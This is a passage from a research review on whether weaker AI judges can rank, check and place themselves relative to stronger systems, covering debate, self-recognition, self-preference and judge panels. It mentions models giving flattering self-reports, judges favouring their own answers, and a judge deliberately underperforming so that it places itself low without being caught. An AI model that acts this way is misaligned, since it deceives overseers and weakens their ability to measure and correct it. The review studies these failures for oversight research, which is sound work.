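The two larger Claude models were steadier than Haiku, but their rankings were further from the voters'. With nine systems, the difference between 0.89 and 0.67 amounts to only four pairs. Han and Kim also caution that closer agreement with voters doesn't make Haiku's verdicts more correct, since the larger models' rankings may reflect qualities that voters overlook. The answers come from a 2025 dataset, so the newest judges were probably stronger than the systems they ranked. The results are therefore limited evidence about weak judges, but they show that a capable judge can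 rank systems quite differently from the chosen reference.

### Good rankings from poor verdicts

In that table, Haiku shows weak agreement on single pairs but produces a ranking close to the voters'. This is partly because errors average out over many questions, just as a judge's small advantage over chance adds up to a reliable majority.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge that knows few of the answers. Suppose one system is right on 50% of the questions and another on 5%, with independent errors. Suppose also that the judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time when exactly one is correct, and guesses when both or neither are correct. It will then prefer the stronger system in 54.5% of comparisons. Over 180 comparisons, roughly the number per pair of systems on SimpleQA, it has about an 89% chance of favouring the stronger system overall, even though it picks the wrong answer 40%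 of the time when only one is correct.

The quality of a judge's ranking also depends on which pairs it gets wrong. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on 60% of pairs. Judges that made their errors on pairs far apart in quality produced much worse rankings than judges whose errors were spread evenly. Confusing two neighbours changes a ranking only slightly, but a judge that often prefers a very weak candidate to a very strong one moves both towards the middle.

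They then tested six small judges on school reading passages and student essays that people had rated, rather than on answers from language models. On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B made the same choice in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Whenever its choice changed with the order, Gemma had picked the first text both times. But it was more consistent on pairs far apart in difficulty, and its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. Across all the tests, consistency on widely separated pairs predicted ranking quality (a correlation of 0.90) much better than overall consistency did.

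*Judging the Judges* (2024), an older study, had nine models take a test and found a similar pattern. Several judges disagreed with human graders about individual answers but still ranked the models much as the humans did.

Averaging has limits, though, as Han and Kim's data show. The voters had a sizeable preference on 23 pairs of systems. Haiku needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce that preference reliably on 22 of them. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 of them at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts, because its preferences leaned the other way or were too close to even.

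### When the judge has to rule on a single answer

An overseer often needs to know whether a particular answer is correct, and can't learn that from a good ranking of systems. Debate experiments test this harder task by having strong models present arguments and a weaker judge decide each case.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model acts as critic and agrees or disagrees. A weaker judge then rules the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers score the rulings with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. They also review transcripts to see how often judges that ruled correctly had checked the solution themselves.

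| Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in score with a critic | Correct rulings with a check, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
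| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

In the last two rows, the critic made no significant difference to the score, and the judges checked less after seeing its opinion, which they tended to summarise as testimony. The size of the gap doesn't explain this, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and still benefited. But in both failed pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Five pairings are too few to tell whether this or the reduced checking explains the failures. The gain for the large Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

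One of the judges that stopped checking is gpt-oss-20b, which also put more than 90% of pairs of systems in the right order on four benchmarks. Its preferences over thousands of comparisons are enough to rank systems, but an overseer could not rely on it to examine a particular solution when a stronger model has already given an opinion.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. The small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what guessing would give.

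The title overstates the contrast, because the researchers recruited people so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, which left plenty of room for correction, while most of the leading models already knew most of the answers. When prompts gave the models true and false beliefs in equal numbers, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from just over 50% accuracy to about 60%. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve overall. Debate made it slightly more accurate when it started with a true belief and less accurate when it started with a false one.

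In this design, the same strong model argues both sides, so even a judge that recognised the model's capability perfectly could not use that to tell which side was right.

### From preferences to awareness of a gap

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models that are now old judge answers to mathematics problems that only one of two models had solved. The judges could say that both answers were correct, only one was, or neither was. When the weaker model had solved the problem, a judge that preferred strong models would reach a different verdict from one that preferred correct answers. The judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model had the correct answer, but was often below 20% when the weaker model had it.

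Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges are biased towards stronger models, perhaps because they write more convincingly. They could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from features of style alone. If they are right, judges respond to something that correlates with capability, even when it leads them to the wrong answer. But some of the errors may have been verdicts of "both" or "neither" rather than choices of one answer. Questions that a strong model gets wrong are also likely to be too hard for the judge, which might accept the mistake because it would make the same one.

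Even a clear preference for the stronger system's answers would not show that the judge knew the system was stronger than itself. In Remeli and Hardt's experiment, the judge sees two answers at a time and keeps no memory of earlier pairs. The researchers calculate the ranking of the systems from its verdicts. They never ask the judge to compare its own knowledge with that of the systems, and its place in the accuracy ranking doesn't affect how they score its verdicts. Gpt-oss-20b could have ranked the systems on SimpleQA just as well if it had believed it was the best of them.

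The marking prompt made such awareness even harder to detect. It told the judge to guess when it didn't know the answer and to reply with a single letter, so the judge couldn't say when a question was beyond its ability.

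## Evidence on whether models can place themselves among candidates

No published experiment seems to have given a judge model anonymous answers and asked whether they came from a more capable system than itself. The saturation study asked judges to compare pairs of systems, and Remeli and Hardt asked theirs which answer was correct. Mahran proves theorems about what an agent can learn about its own limits but reports no experiments. The evidence on self-placement therefore comes from related tasks, in which models predict their own performance, try to identify their own answers, or grade those answers alongside others.

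Some studies address the question only indirectly. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which describes a policy assistant for students, GPT-5.4 scored answers from seven models, including itself, and its own answers ranked first. The benchmark was too small for the researchers to confirm or rule out self-preference. Even if the ranking was deserved, it wouldn't show that GPT-5.4 judged itself the strongest of the seven, because the model was scoring answers against a rubric.

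A judge's direct answer about its own rank would also need checking, and Mahran shows that some false self-reports are easier to expose than others. If a model claims to distinguish two inputs that it confuses, a tester who can distinguish them can send both and see it fail on at least one. If it claims to confuse two inputs that it can distinguish, it can treat them alike from then on, and no behavioural test will contradict the claim. Self-placement probably has the same weakness. A benchmark can expose a judge that places itself too high, but a judge with a reason to look weak could place itself low and then underperform on the benchmark too.

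### Why ordering is not enough

To place itself, a judge must estimate both the source's capability and its own on the same scale. It can order two sources without estimating its own capability.

Suppose a judge with a capability of 1.0 reads answers from eight sources. Four are weaker, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four are stronger, at 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. If the judge estimates every source's capability perfectly, it orders all 28 pairs of sources correctly, and where it places itself among them depends entirely on its estimate of its own capability.

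| Judge's estimate of itself | Weaker sources placed correctly | Stronger sources placed correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 75% |
| 1.0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% |
| 2.0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% |

At an estimate of 2.0, the judge orders the sources perfectly but scores no better than chance. It mistakes every stronger system for a weaker one, which is the error that matters most for oversight. Conversely, a judge could correctly sort all eight sources into stronger and weaker than itself and still be unable to order the four in either group.

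In an unrelated field, language models were also better at ordering items than at placing them on a scale. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026), models compared the positions of political parties and, in separate sessions, assigned each party to one of four levels. Their comparisons scored more than twice the baseline, but their placements scored below it. Even with credit for neighbouring levels, the models scored 58.8%, while giving the best single answer every time would have scored 80.7%. The models tended to place parties too high. When the prompt supplied the correct values, placement accuracy rose from 22.4% to 95.6%, so the models evidently understood the scale.

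Despite a shift of this kind, a judge's comparisons would still be correct if it overestimated itself and every source by the same amount. Errors harm self-placement when they affect the judge's view of itself differently from its view of other systems.

### What models know about their own ability

*Strangers to Themselves* covers twelve models and nine evaluations. Most of the evaluations measure conduct, such as giving in to pressure or breaking a policy, and each has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the researchers measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They ask the model to predict its rate for each condition, then correlate the predictions with the measured rates. They also ask it to predict the rates for "capable AI agents in general". If a model knows something about itself in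 particular, its predictions about itself should fit its behaviour better than its predictions about AI in general.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation, all nine evaluations | Correlation, capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
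| Exact test questions, asked about AI in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Models' reports improved when they saw the exact questions, but not when they were asked about themselves rather than a generic agent. The reports seem to have reflected general information about AI assistants. This was also true of the frontier models in the study (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), whose self-reports had a correlation only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, which is not significant. The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was to make the reports more flattering. On harmful behaviours, models put their own rates 15 percentage points below the rates they gave for a generic agent.

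These results are weaker evidence about self-placement than they first appear. In the capability evaluation, the models largely found the same subjects hard, and the researchers estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so each model had almost no distinctive strengths or weaknesses to predict. The correlation also ignores a model's overall level. A model that predicts 95% on an easy subject and 75% on a hard one, but gets 75% and 55%, has ordered the subjects perfectly while overrating itself by 20 points. That error would make it put itself in the wrong place among other systems.

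Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked models that take both images and text to predict their own accuracy on kinds of visual tasks, such as counting objects or reading charts. The prompt defined one kind of task, showed two examples and asked what percentage of 100 new questions the model would answer correctly. Of 26 open models, 23 overestimated their accuracy. The average prediction was 84% and the average result was 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18.

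These errors are large enough to reverse a ranking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted an accuracy 18 points below its actual one, so its prediction was at most 82%. Ranking models by their own predictions would therefore put an average open model, which predicted 84%, above Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A model could predict its overall accuracy well and still be wrong about where it was weak. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% and reached 87%, but it predicted that it would do worst at finding small details in high-resolution images, where it scored 94%. Across the open models, predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task only 52% of the time, close to chance. When Kim and Moon asked directly which of two kinds a model would do better on, 42% of the choices were correct. Comparing the other models' average accuracy on the two kinds identified the harder one 94% of the time. A judge that makes errors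 like these might place itself roughly correctly overall but still misjudge whether a source is stronger at a particular task.

The errors in overall level are the opposite of those in Mahbub and Feng's comparisons of answers, where DeepSeek-V3 tended to favour its own answers and weaker models tended to favour other models' answers. A model that predicts its score in advance can use only a general impression of itself, whereas a model comparing two answers can react to the texts. A self-placement test might therefore produce opposite errors depending on whether the prompt includes the judge's own answer.

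In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) studied self-assessment on single questions, so that a small model could answer what it could and pass the rest to a larger one. Before answering, eleven models, from about 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, predicted whether a judge would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions came from medicine, general facts, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university examinations. Given only the question, the smaller models usually did no better than random guessing, and some did worse. Some were overconfident and others underconfident. Reasoning models were often better.

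The comparison of zero-shot predictions in *RPRA* seems to conflict with *Strangers to Themselves*, where frontier models had no advantage in knowing themselves. But a larger model may predict its grades better because it knows more about which questions are hard for models generally. *Strangers to Themselves* separates this general knowledge from self-knowledge, unlike the comparison in *RPRA*. General knowledge also does little to help a model place itself among candidates, because a judge that recognises a competition problem as hard for every model should lower its expectations of both itself and the source.

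Models may be able to learn some self-knowledge through training. Mahran cites work by Binder and colleagues in which models learned to predict their own behaviour better than another model could. In *Strangers to Themselves*, training on a record of a model's behaviour also improved some predictions, but the gains didn't carry over to other behaviours. The training also changed the model's behaviour, so the trained model was partly describing how it had behaved before training.

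### Recognising one's own answer

A judge that can identify its own answer can compare the other answer with it to assess whether the other source is stronger. If it mistakes the other answer for its own, it will get the comparison backwards and take a stronger source for a weaker one, or the reverse.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov et al., 2024) tested ten leading models of the time with a method based on the security questions banks use to identify customers. Each model wrote questions whose answers should help it recognise itself, such as a request to choose any entity and describe three of its unique attributes. All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker, then asked each model to pick out its own answer from sets of two, three or five. They varied the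 order of the answers to control for position bias and collected more than 45,000 verdicts per model.

No model recognised its own answers consistently. A few exceeded 90% on particular questions, usually because their answers had a distinctive opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. Models did no better on questions they had written. When shown pairs of answers and asked which one they had written, weaker models consistently chose the answers of stronger models, while stronger models chose their own. The resulting order of models resembled their ranking on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, although GPT-4's position clearly differed. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers instead asked models which answer they preferred.

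The models seem to have used a shortcut, labeling the better answer as their own. Suppose a weak judge compares its answers to 100 questions with those of a stronger source and rates the source's answer higher on 70. If it labels the higher-rated answer as its own each time, it will be wrong on those 70 questions, and its recognition accuracy will be 30%. Its ratings reflect a real difference between the two systems, but it usually attributes the answers to the wrong one.

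The mistake would also reverse how the judge ranks itself against the other source. It would claim the 70 better answers as its own and attribute its own weaker ones to the source. If then asked whether the source was more capable, it would probably say no. Labelling the judge's answers could lead it to the opposite conclusion from the same texts, since it would see that the source did better on 70 of 100 questions. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

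An experimenter who knows which source wrote each answer can learn from the judge's mistakes. A recognition accuracy of 30% is as far from chance as 70%, and it shows that the judge usually prefers the other source's answers. Davidson and colleagues' results therefore contain a rough ranking that includes each judge, even though the judges believed they had written the better answers.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, measured how strongly the shortcut depends on the gap between judge and source. They tested 21 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, on summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions, and code. In one format, the judge saw two answers and had to say which was its own. In another, the judge saw a single answer and had to say whether that answer was its own. The researchers told the judge in the prompt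 that half of the answers were its own. The second format looks much like self-placement, because the judge sees one anonymous text and is asked how the text's source relates to itself.

The researchers measured capability with Chatbot Arena's Elo scores, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of votes. They fitted straight lines to the judges' accuracy against the judge's Elo lead over the source. For every 100 Elo points of lead, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points for pairs and 6 percentage points for single answers. The following values come from those lines.

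| Source's strength relative to the judge | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on single answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points weaker | 90% | 66% |
| Equal | 60% | 54% |
| 100 points stronger | 45% | 48% |
| 200 points stronger | 30% | 42% |

On pairs, the average judge would thus claim as its own the answer of a source 200 points stronger about 70% of the time. The line is flatter for single answers partly because half of each score comes from the judge's own answers, which stay the same whatever the other source is. Individual results scatter widely around the fitted lines. The gap in strength explains between 23% and 34% of the variation in accuracy for a given judge and type of text.

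If judges relied on quality alone, they should do no better than chance against a source of equal strength. On pairs, 21 of the 23 judges with an Elo score had a fitted accuracy above 50% against such a source, and for 17 of them the whole margin of error was above 50%. The fitted values ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 78% for Qwen 3.0 80B. Many judges therefore probably have some ability to recognise their own text. But the average was 60%, so a source needs to lead the judge by only about 66 Elo points before the quality shortcut outweighs that ability.

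Across all pairs of models in St. Amand and colleagues' study, judges with higher Elo scores were better at recognising their own text, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.80 depending on the type of text. When the researchers looked only at pairs within 20 Elo points of each other, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. This suggests that strong models mostly seemed better at recognising themselves because they were usually compared with weaker models. The evidence is thin, however, because few pairs were this close and many of those came from the same developer. Two models with equal Elo scores may also differ in quality on a particular task, and the researchers didn't control for the length or correctness of the answers.

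Earlier results fit the same pattern. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had three models pick out their own summaries of articles. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 did poorly at telling its own from GPT-4's. All three were best at distinguishing their summaries from human-written ones.

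A judge could in principle rely on how surprising an answer's wording is to it, which has nothing to do with quality. A language model assigns a probability to every word, and text that it would have written itself tends to be unsurprising. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) relates self-recognition to this kind of surprise and reports very high accuracy at telling a model's own text from that of people and other models, even from a sentence or two. A weak judge that relied on surprise could conclude that a better answer wasn't its own because it would have worded the answer differently. But surprise wouldn't show whether the other source was stronger or weaker, since text from a much weaker system may be just as surprising.

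An experimenter can also ask the judge to ignore quality. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) instructs the model to focus on its own reasoning strategy, explanation structure and level of detail, and not to judge whether a response is better in general. This may not remove the shortcut, because a model that judges its own reasoning to be careful will still attribute the more careful answer to itself.

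### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A judge may favour its own answers because they are better. If it chooses its own answer in 70 of 100 comparisons, and an answer key shows that this answer was better in 65 of those 70, only the other five suggest a bias.

On hard questions, an answer key isn't enough to show whether a judge favours its own answers. Suppose a judge got a question wrong, the other source got it right, and the judge prefers its own wrong answer. It may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to recognise the mistake it has just made. To tell these apart, an experimenter can replace the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a third model. If the judge chooses its own wrong answer 60% of the time and the third model's 52% of the time, only the difference of eight percentage points could come from authorship. Even that difference may overstate the bias, because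 the judge's own mistake fits its reasoning better than another model's mistake does.

Confounds like this one appear to have inflated the earlier evidence. In a 2026 reanalysis of 37,448 queries, only 51% of earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Some of the others may still reflect real effects too small for the data to confirm. But a judge's preference for its own answers is unreliable evidence that it overrates itself unless the experimenter has checked how it treats comparable answers from others.

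Self-preference also doesn't show that a judge knows which answer is its own. St. Amand and colleagues found that how often models claimed an answer as their own was closely related to how often they called it better. When models compared pairs of answers, one rate explained 61% to 89% of the variation in the other. This could be because models claim the answers they prefer, or because they recognise their own answers and prefer them for that reason.

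To test whether recognising text as their own makes models prefer it, the researchers trained three models to recognise their own text, then had them rank answers to 805 instructions. After training on pairs of conversational answers, gpt-oss-20b moved its own text up by 0.76 places on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B moved its own up by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own text lower in five of seven training conditions. The researchers also trained gpt-oss-20b to claim Qwen's text as its own, after which it moved Qwen's text up by 1.14 places. Preference followed the text the model had learned to claim, so belief about authorship can apparently change how at least some models judge quality.

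This complicates any attempt to improve self-placement by teaching judges to recognise their own work. A judge that stopped mistaking the stronger system's answers for its own would be comparing the candidates with its actual work, but it might also start to favour its own text and so place itself too high. St. Amand and colleagues didn't check whether training made the judges' rankings more or less accurate.

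### Supplying an estimate of the judge's own level

The simplest way to tell a judge how capable it is would be to put its past results in the prompt. Kim and Moon gave their models a record of 2, 5 or 15 earlier questions of the same kind, with the model's answers marked right or wrong. The models mostly repeated the share they had got right. A correct number may be enough for self-placement, even though repeating it shows no insight. But the record has to be long. If a model's true accuracy is 72%, its score on 15 questions will typically be off by about 12 points, as much as the open models' average overestimate. With 165 questions, 15 from each of the 11 kinds that Kim and Moon scored, the typical error falls to 3.5 points.

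Ashley and colleagues used a shorter summary, a "report card" listing the grade a model had most often received on each dataset. The card raised the accuracy of the models' predictions by up to 55%, averaged over the datasets, with the largest gains for small models and those without extended reasoning. It often failed to help on scientific programming. A model could predict better with the card by working out which dataset a question came from and repeating the grade listed there, without judging the question's difficulty.

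Training can replace the record in the prompt. Ashley and colleagues obtained similar gains by training models on their own past grades. Kim and Moon trained models to predict their own accuracy, and the models gave roughly the right level even for kinds of task left out of the training. However, they identified the harder of two such kinds only 48% to 68% of the time. Models trained on another model's accuracy gave that model's level instead, so the training had taught them an accuracy level to report rather than how to examine themselves. A judge trained this way would presumably keep reporting its old level after an update changed its accuracy.

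Models may also have information about themselves that they don't report. Kim and Moon had each model answer five unmarked questions of each kind and averaged the probability it assigned to its own answers. In 23 of 26 open models, this average tracked weaknesses particular to the model, meaning tasks where it did worse than other models' results would suggest. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the predictions that models stated in advance. The confidence that models stated after each answer tracked these weaknesses only weakly. An experimenter with access to the probabilities could pass them on to the judge, although a correlation of 0.26 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

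Even if a judge has a perfect record showing that it solves 72% of a set of questions, it still has to guess from the text of an answer how many the source would solve. The experimenter could add labelled answers from several systems with known scores, including the judge itself, so that the judge has examples of how systems with different scores answer.

Testing the same judge with and without its true score would show whether it lacks an estimate of its own ability or of the sources' ability. In the example of the eight sources, a judge that estimated its own score at 2.0 would rise from 50% to 100% balanced accuracy once it knew its true score. A judge that cannot assess the sources would stay near 50% whatever it learned about itself.

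An overseer may be able to make the comparison instead of the judge, by measuring the judge's capability on a benchmark, using the judge's verdicts to estimate the source's capability, and comparing the two numbers. The saturation study already produces such estimates. In its early-2026 cybersecurity task, every system was stronger than the judge. The typical error was about 0.45 units, so an overseer could detect the largest of the systems' leads over the judge but not the smallest.

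## Whether panels are more reliable than single judges

Suppose a judge picks the more capable of two sources 70% of the time. If three such judges make independent errors, their majority vote is right 78% of the time (all three are right 34% of the time, and exactly two are right 44% of the time). With five judges, this rises to 84%. But if the judges always err together, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many vote.

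Real panels are presumably somewhere in between. If three judges share one verdict on half of the questions and judge the rest independently, the majority is right 74% of the time. A similar calculation applies to panels that average scores. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging n judges reduces the error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 independent ones, nine are worth 1.8, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.

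A majority can also do worse than its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time. An experimenter who knew which judge was best would do better to use that judge alone.

The saturation study found that averaging three judges helped in two tasks and made little difference in most others. There is little other direct evidence on panels that judge capability, so the remaining evidence comes from panels that rated the quality of answers or work.

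### Whether judges make the same mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is a poor measure of how alike they are, because accurate models agree often even if they have nothing else in common. Two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% of them. Goel and colleagues therefore measure similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

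For questions with four options and models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, chance agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/3.

The first term covers the questions that both models answer correctly. The second covers those that both get wrong by choosing the same one of the three wrong options. Two models that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 52% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always give the same answer.

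The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. If one model favours option A by 51% to 49% and another favours B by the same margin, the full measure gives them an agreement of 0.5 on that question, whereas counting only their first choices would show complete disagreement.

By this measure, leading models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. The finding dates from early 2025 and concerns models answering questions, not judging answers. But Zhou and colleagues found that judges often check a solution by solving the problem themselves, so shared mistakes in answering could well lead to shared mistakes in judging.

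Goel and colleagues also give an example of how a judge's similarity to a source can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. Adding more Qwen models to a panel might only repeat this error.

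A panel of varied judges isn't always better than a panel of stronger, similar ones. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. That is more accurate than three judges that share every mistake and are each right 75% of the time, but less accurate than three such judges at 80%. The choice depends on how much accuracy the stronger judges add and how many of their errors they share, so an experimenter has to measure both.

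### Panels and systems of similar strength

A panel may rank a wide range of systems well and still fail on the strongest ones. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) ran 25 customer-service agents, which were versions of 14 models from six companies, on retail and airline tasks with a language model playing the customer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 read the transcripts and scored the service from 1 to 7. The researchers compared the rankings from these scores with the agents' success rates, which came mostly from automatic checks of whether an agent had made the right changes to a database.

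Across all 25 agents, whose success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, each judge's ranking correlated with the ranking by success rate at between 0.84 and 0.94. Among the 11 strongest agents, which succeeded 66% to 87% of the time, the correlations were between 0.25 and 0.51. None of these lower correlations was statistically significant, but a test on only 11 agents could easily miss a modest ability to rank them.

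When two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the less successful one in 27 of 87 pairs (31%). For pairs further apart, it did so less than 1% of the time. Averaging the scores of all four judges also gave 27 errors on the 87 close pairs, one more than GPT-5.4 made alone.

Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to the judges getting the same pairs wrong. But they also report 60 close pairs that at least one of five measures got wrong, and all five were wrong on only 4 of them. The five measures include a combined score and a customer satisfaction rating, so the count doesn't show how much the four judges' errors overlap.

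Some of the errors may come from the measured success rates rather than the judgments. For the strongest agents, each rate has a standard error of about three points. If two agents truly differ by five points, their measured rates will rank them in the wrong order about 12% of the time, and no panel could correct that.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the errors at the top of the ranking. The judges Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, from rival companies, both ranked GPT-5.5 first, GPT-5.4 second, and GPT-5.4 with a more random setting third. By success rate, these agents came third, seventh and ninth. The most successful agent, a version of Claude Opus 4.6, was ranked fourth by one judge and ninth by the other. Its success rate was 10 and 13 points higher than those of the two GPT-5.4 agents, and both gaps were more than twice the standard error of the difference. Favouring one's own family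 can't explain the agreement, because an Anthropic judge also ranked the OpenAI agents above Anthropic's own.

Choosing the judges that were best at the task would not have improved the panel. The researchers ran three of the judges as customer-service agents. GPT-5.4 had the lowest success rate, 77%, but tied with Claude Opus 4.8 for producing the best ranking of all 25 agents. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate, 84%, but produced the worst ranking. Because the three are close in ability, this is weak evidence about judges that are much weaker than the systems they judge.

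When the researchers withheld verdicts on pairs whose score gap was within the range of sampling noise, the error on the remaining close pairs fell to 14.8%. However, this left more than half of the close pairs without a verdict.

### When the judges are also contestants

*LLMs Judge Themselves* uses peer ranking, in which the models being evaluated also serve as the panel. Each model ranks all the anonymous answers, including its own, and an answer's average rank determines its place. The method therefore needs no answer key or outside judge.

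A panel can still rank models correctly when each judge prefers its own answer. Suppose each of five models puts its own answer first and orders the other four correctly. From best to worst, the models' average ranks are 1.8, 2.4, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2. These are closer together than the true ranks of 1 to 5, but the order is right. The panel is more likely to get the order wrong when some models favour themselves more than others do and the best models are close in quality.

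This seems to have happened in *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study by a company that runs an online research agent. *K-Bench* gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to the agent, for a total of 1,602 runs. Three judges scored every run from 0 to 10 after opening the files it had produced, without seeing the model's name. Two of the judges, gpt-5.6-sol and grok-4.5, were also among the nine models tested. The table shows the average scores for the two leading models.

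| Judge | Score for gpt-5.6-sol | Score for claude-opus-5 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| grok-4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| qwen3.8-max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Average | 8.04 | 7.62 |

Gpt-5.6-sol comes first on average, but only because of its own scores. Both other judges put claude-opus-5 first by a small margin.

Brueckner and colleagues measure self-preference by subtracting the average score a judge gives everyone else from the score it gives itself. They then subtract the same difference calculated from the other judges' scores. This corrects for judges that are strict with everyone and for models that really are better than the rest. Self-preference was 0.11 points for grok-4.5 and 0.83 points for gpt-5.6-sol. The gpt-5.6-sol figure is about twice the 0.42-point gap between first and second place.

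Ignoring the scores that judges give themselves would make matters worse here, widening gpt-5.6-sol's lead from 0.42 to about 0.5 points. gpt-5.6-sol is a strict judge, so even its favourable score for itself, 7.90, is below the 8.11 average from the other judges. Its low score for claude-opus-5 decides the ranking. Removing gpt-5.6-sol from the panel altogether would put claude-opus-5 ahead by about 0.1 points.

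A majority vote would also favour claude-opus-5, but it would not be an independent check. The judges separately rated whether each run would fully satisfy the user. In 335 cases, two judges answered yes and one answered no, and gpt-5.6-sol gave the no in 311 of them. The majority is therefore mostly the shared verdict of grok-4.5 and qwen3.8-max. No human scored the runs, so it is unclear whether gpt-5.6-sol was biased against claude-opus-5 or detected faults that the other two missed.

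Kendall's W, a common measure of agreement that equals 1 when all judges give the same ranking, was 0.955 for the nine models despite this dispute. As with the customer-service agents, a panel can agree almost completely about a wide range of systems without settling the order of the best ones.

Peer ranking is also difficult when one contestant is much stronger than the others, because only weaker models judge its answer if self-assessments are excluded. Some methods give more weight to judgments from models that have won more comparisons. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* describes one such method, Full Triplet Ranking, by Dhurandhar and colleagues. These methods assume that good contestants make good judges, which did not hold for the three judges that Bodhwani and colleagues tried as agents.

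### Weighting judges without an answer key

If the judges' errors were independent and the experimenter knew how often each judge was right, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p would be the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In the example with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the best judge outvotes the other two together. Without an answer key, the accuracies are unknown and the weights have to be estimated from the verdicts.

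*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* does this by adding one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that judge k prefers system i to system j becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

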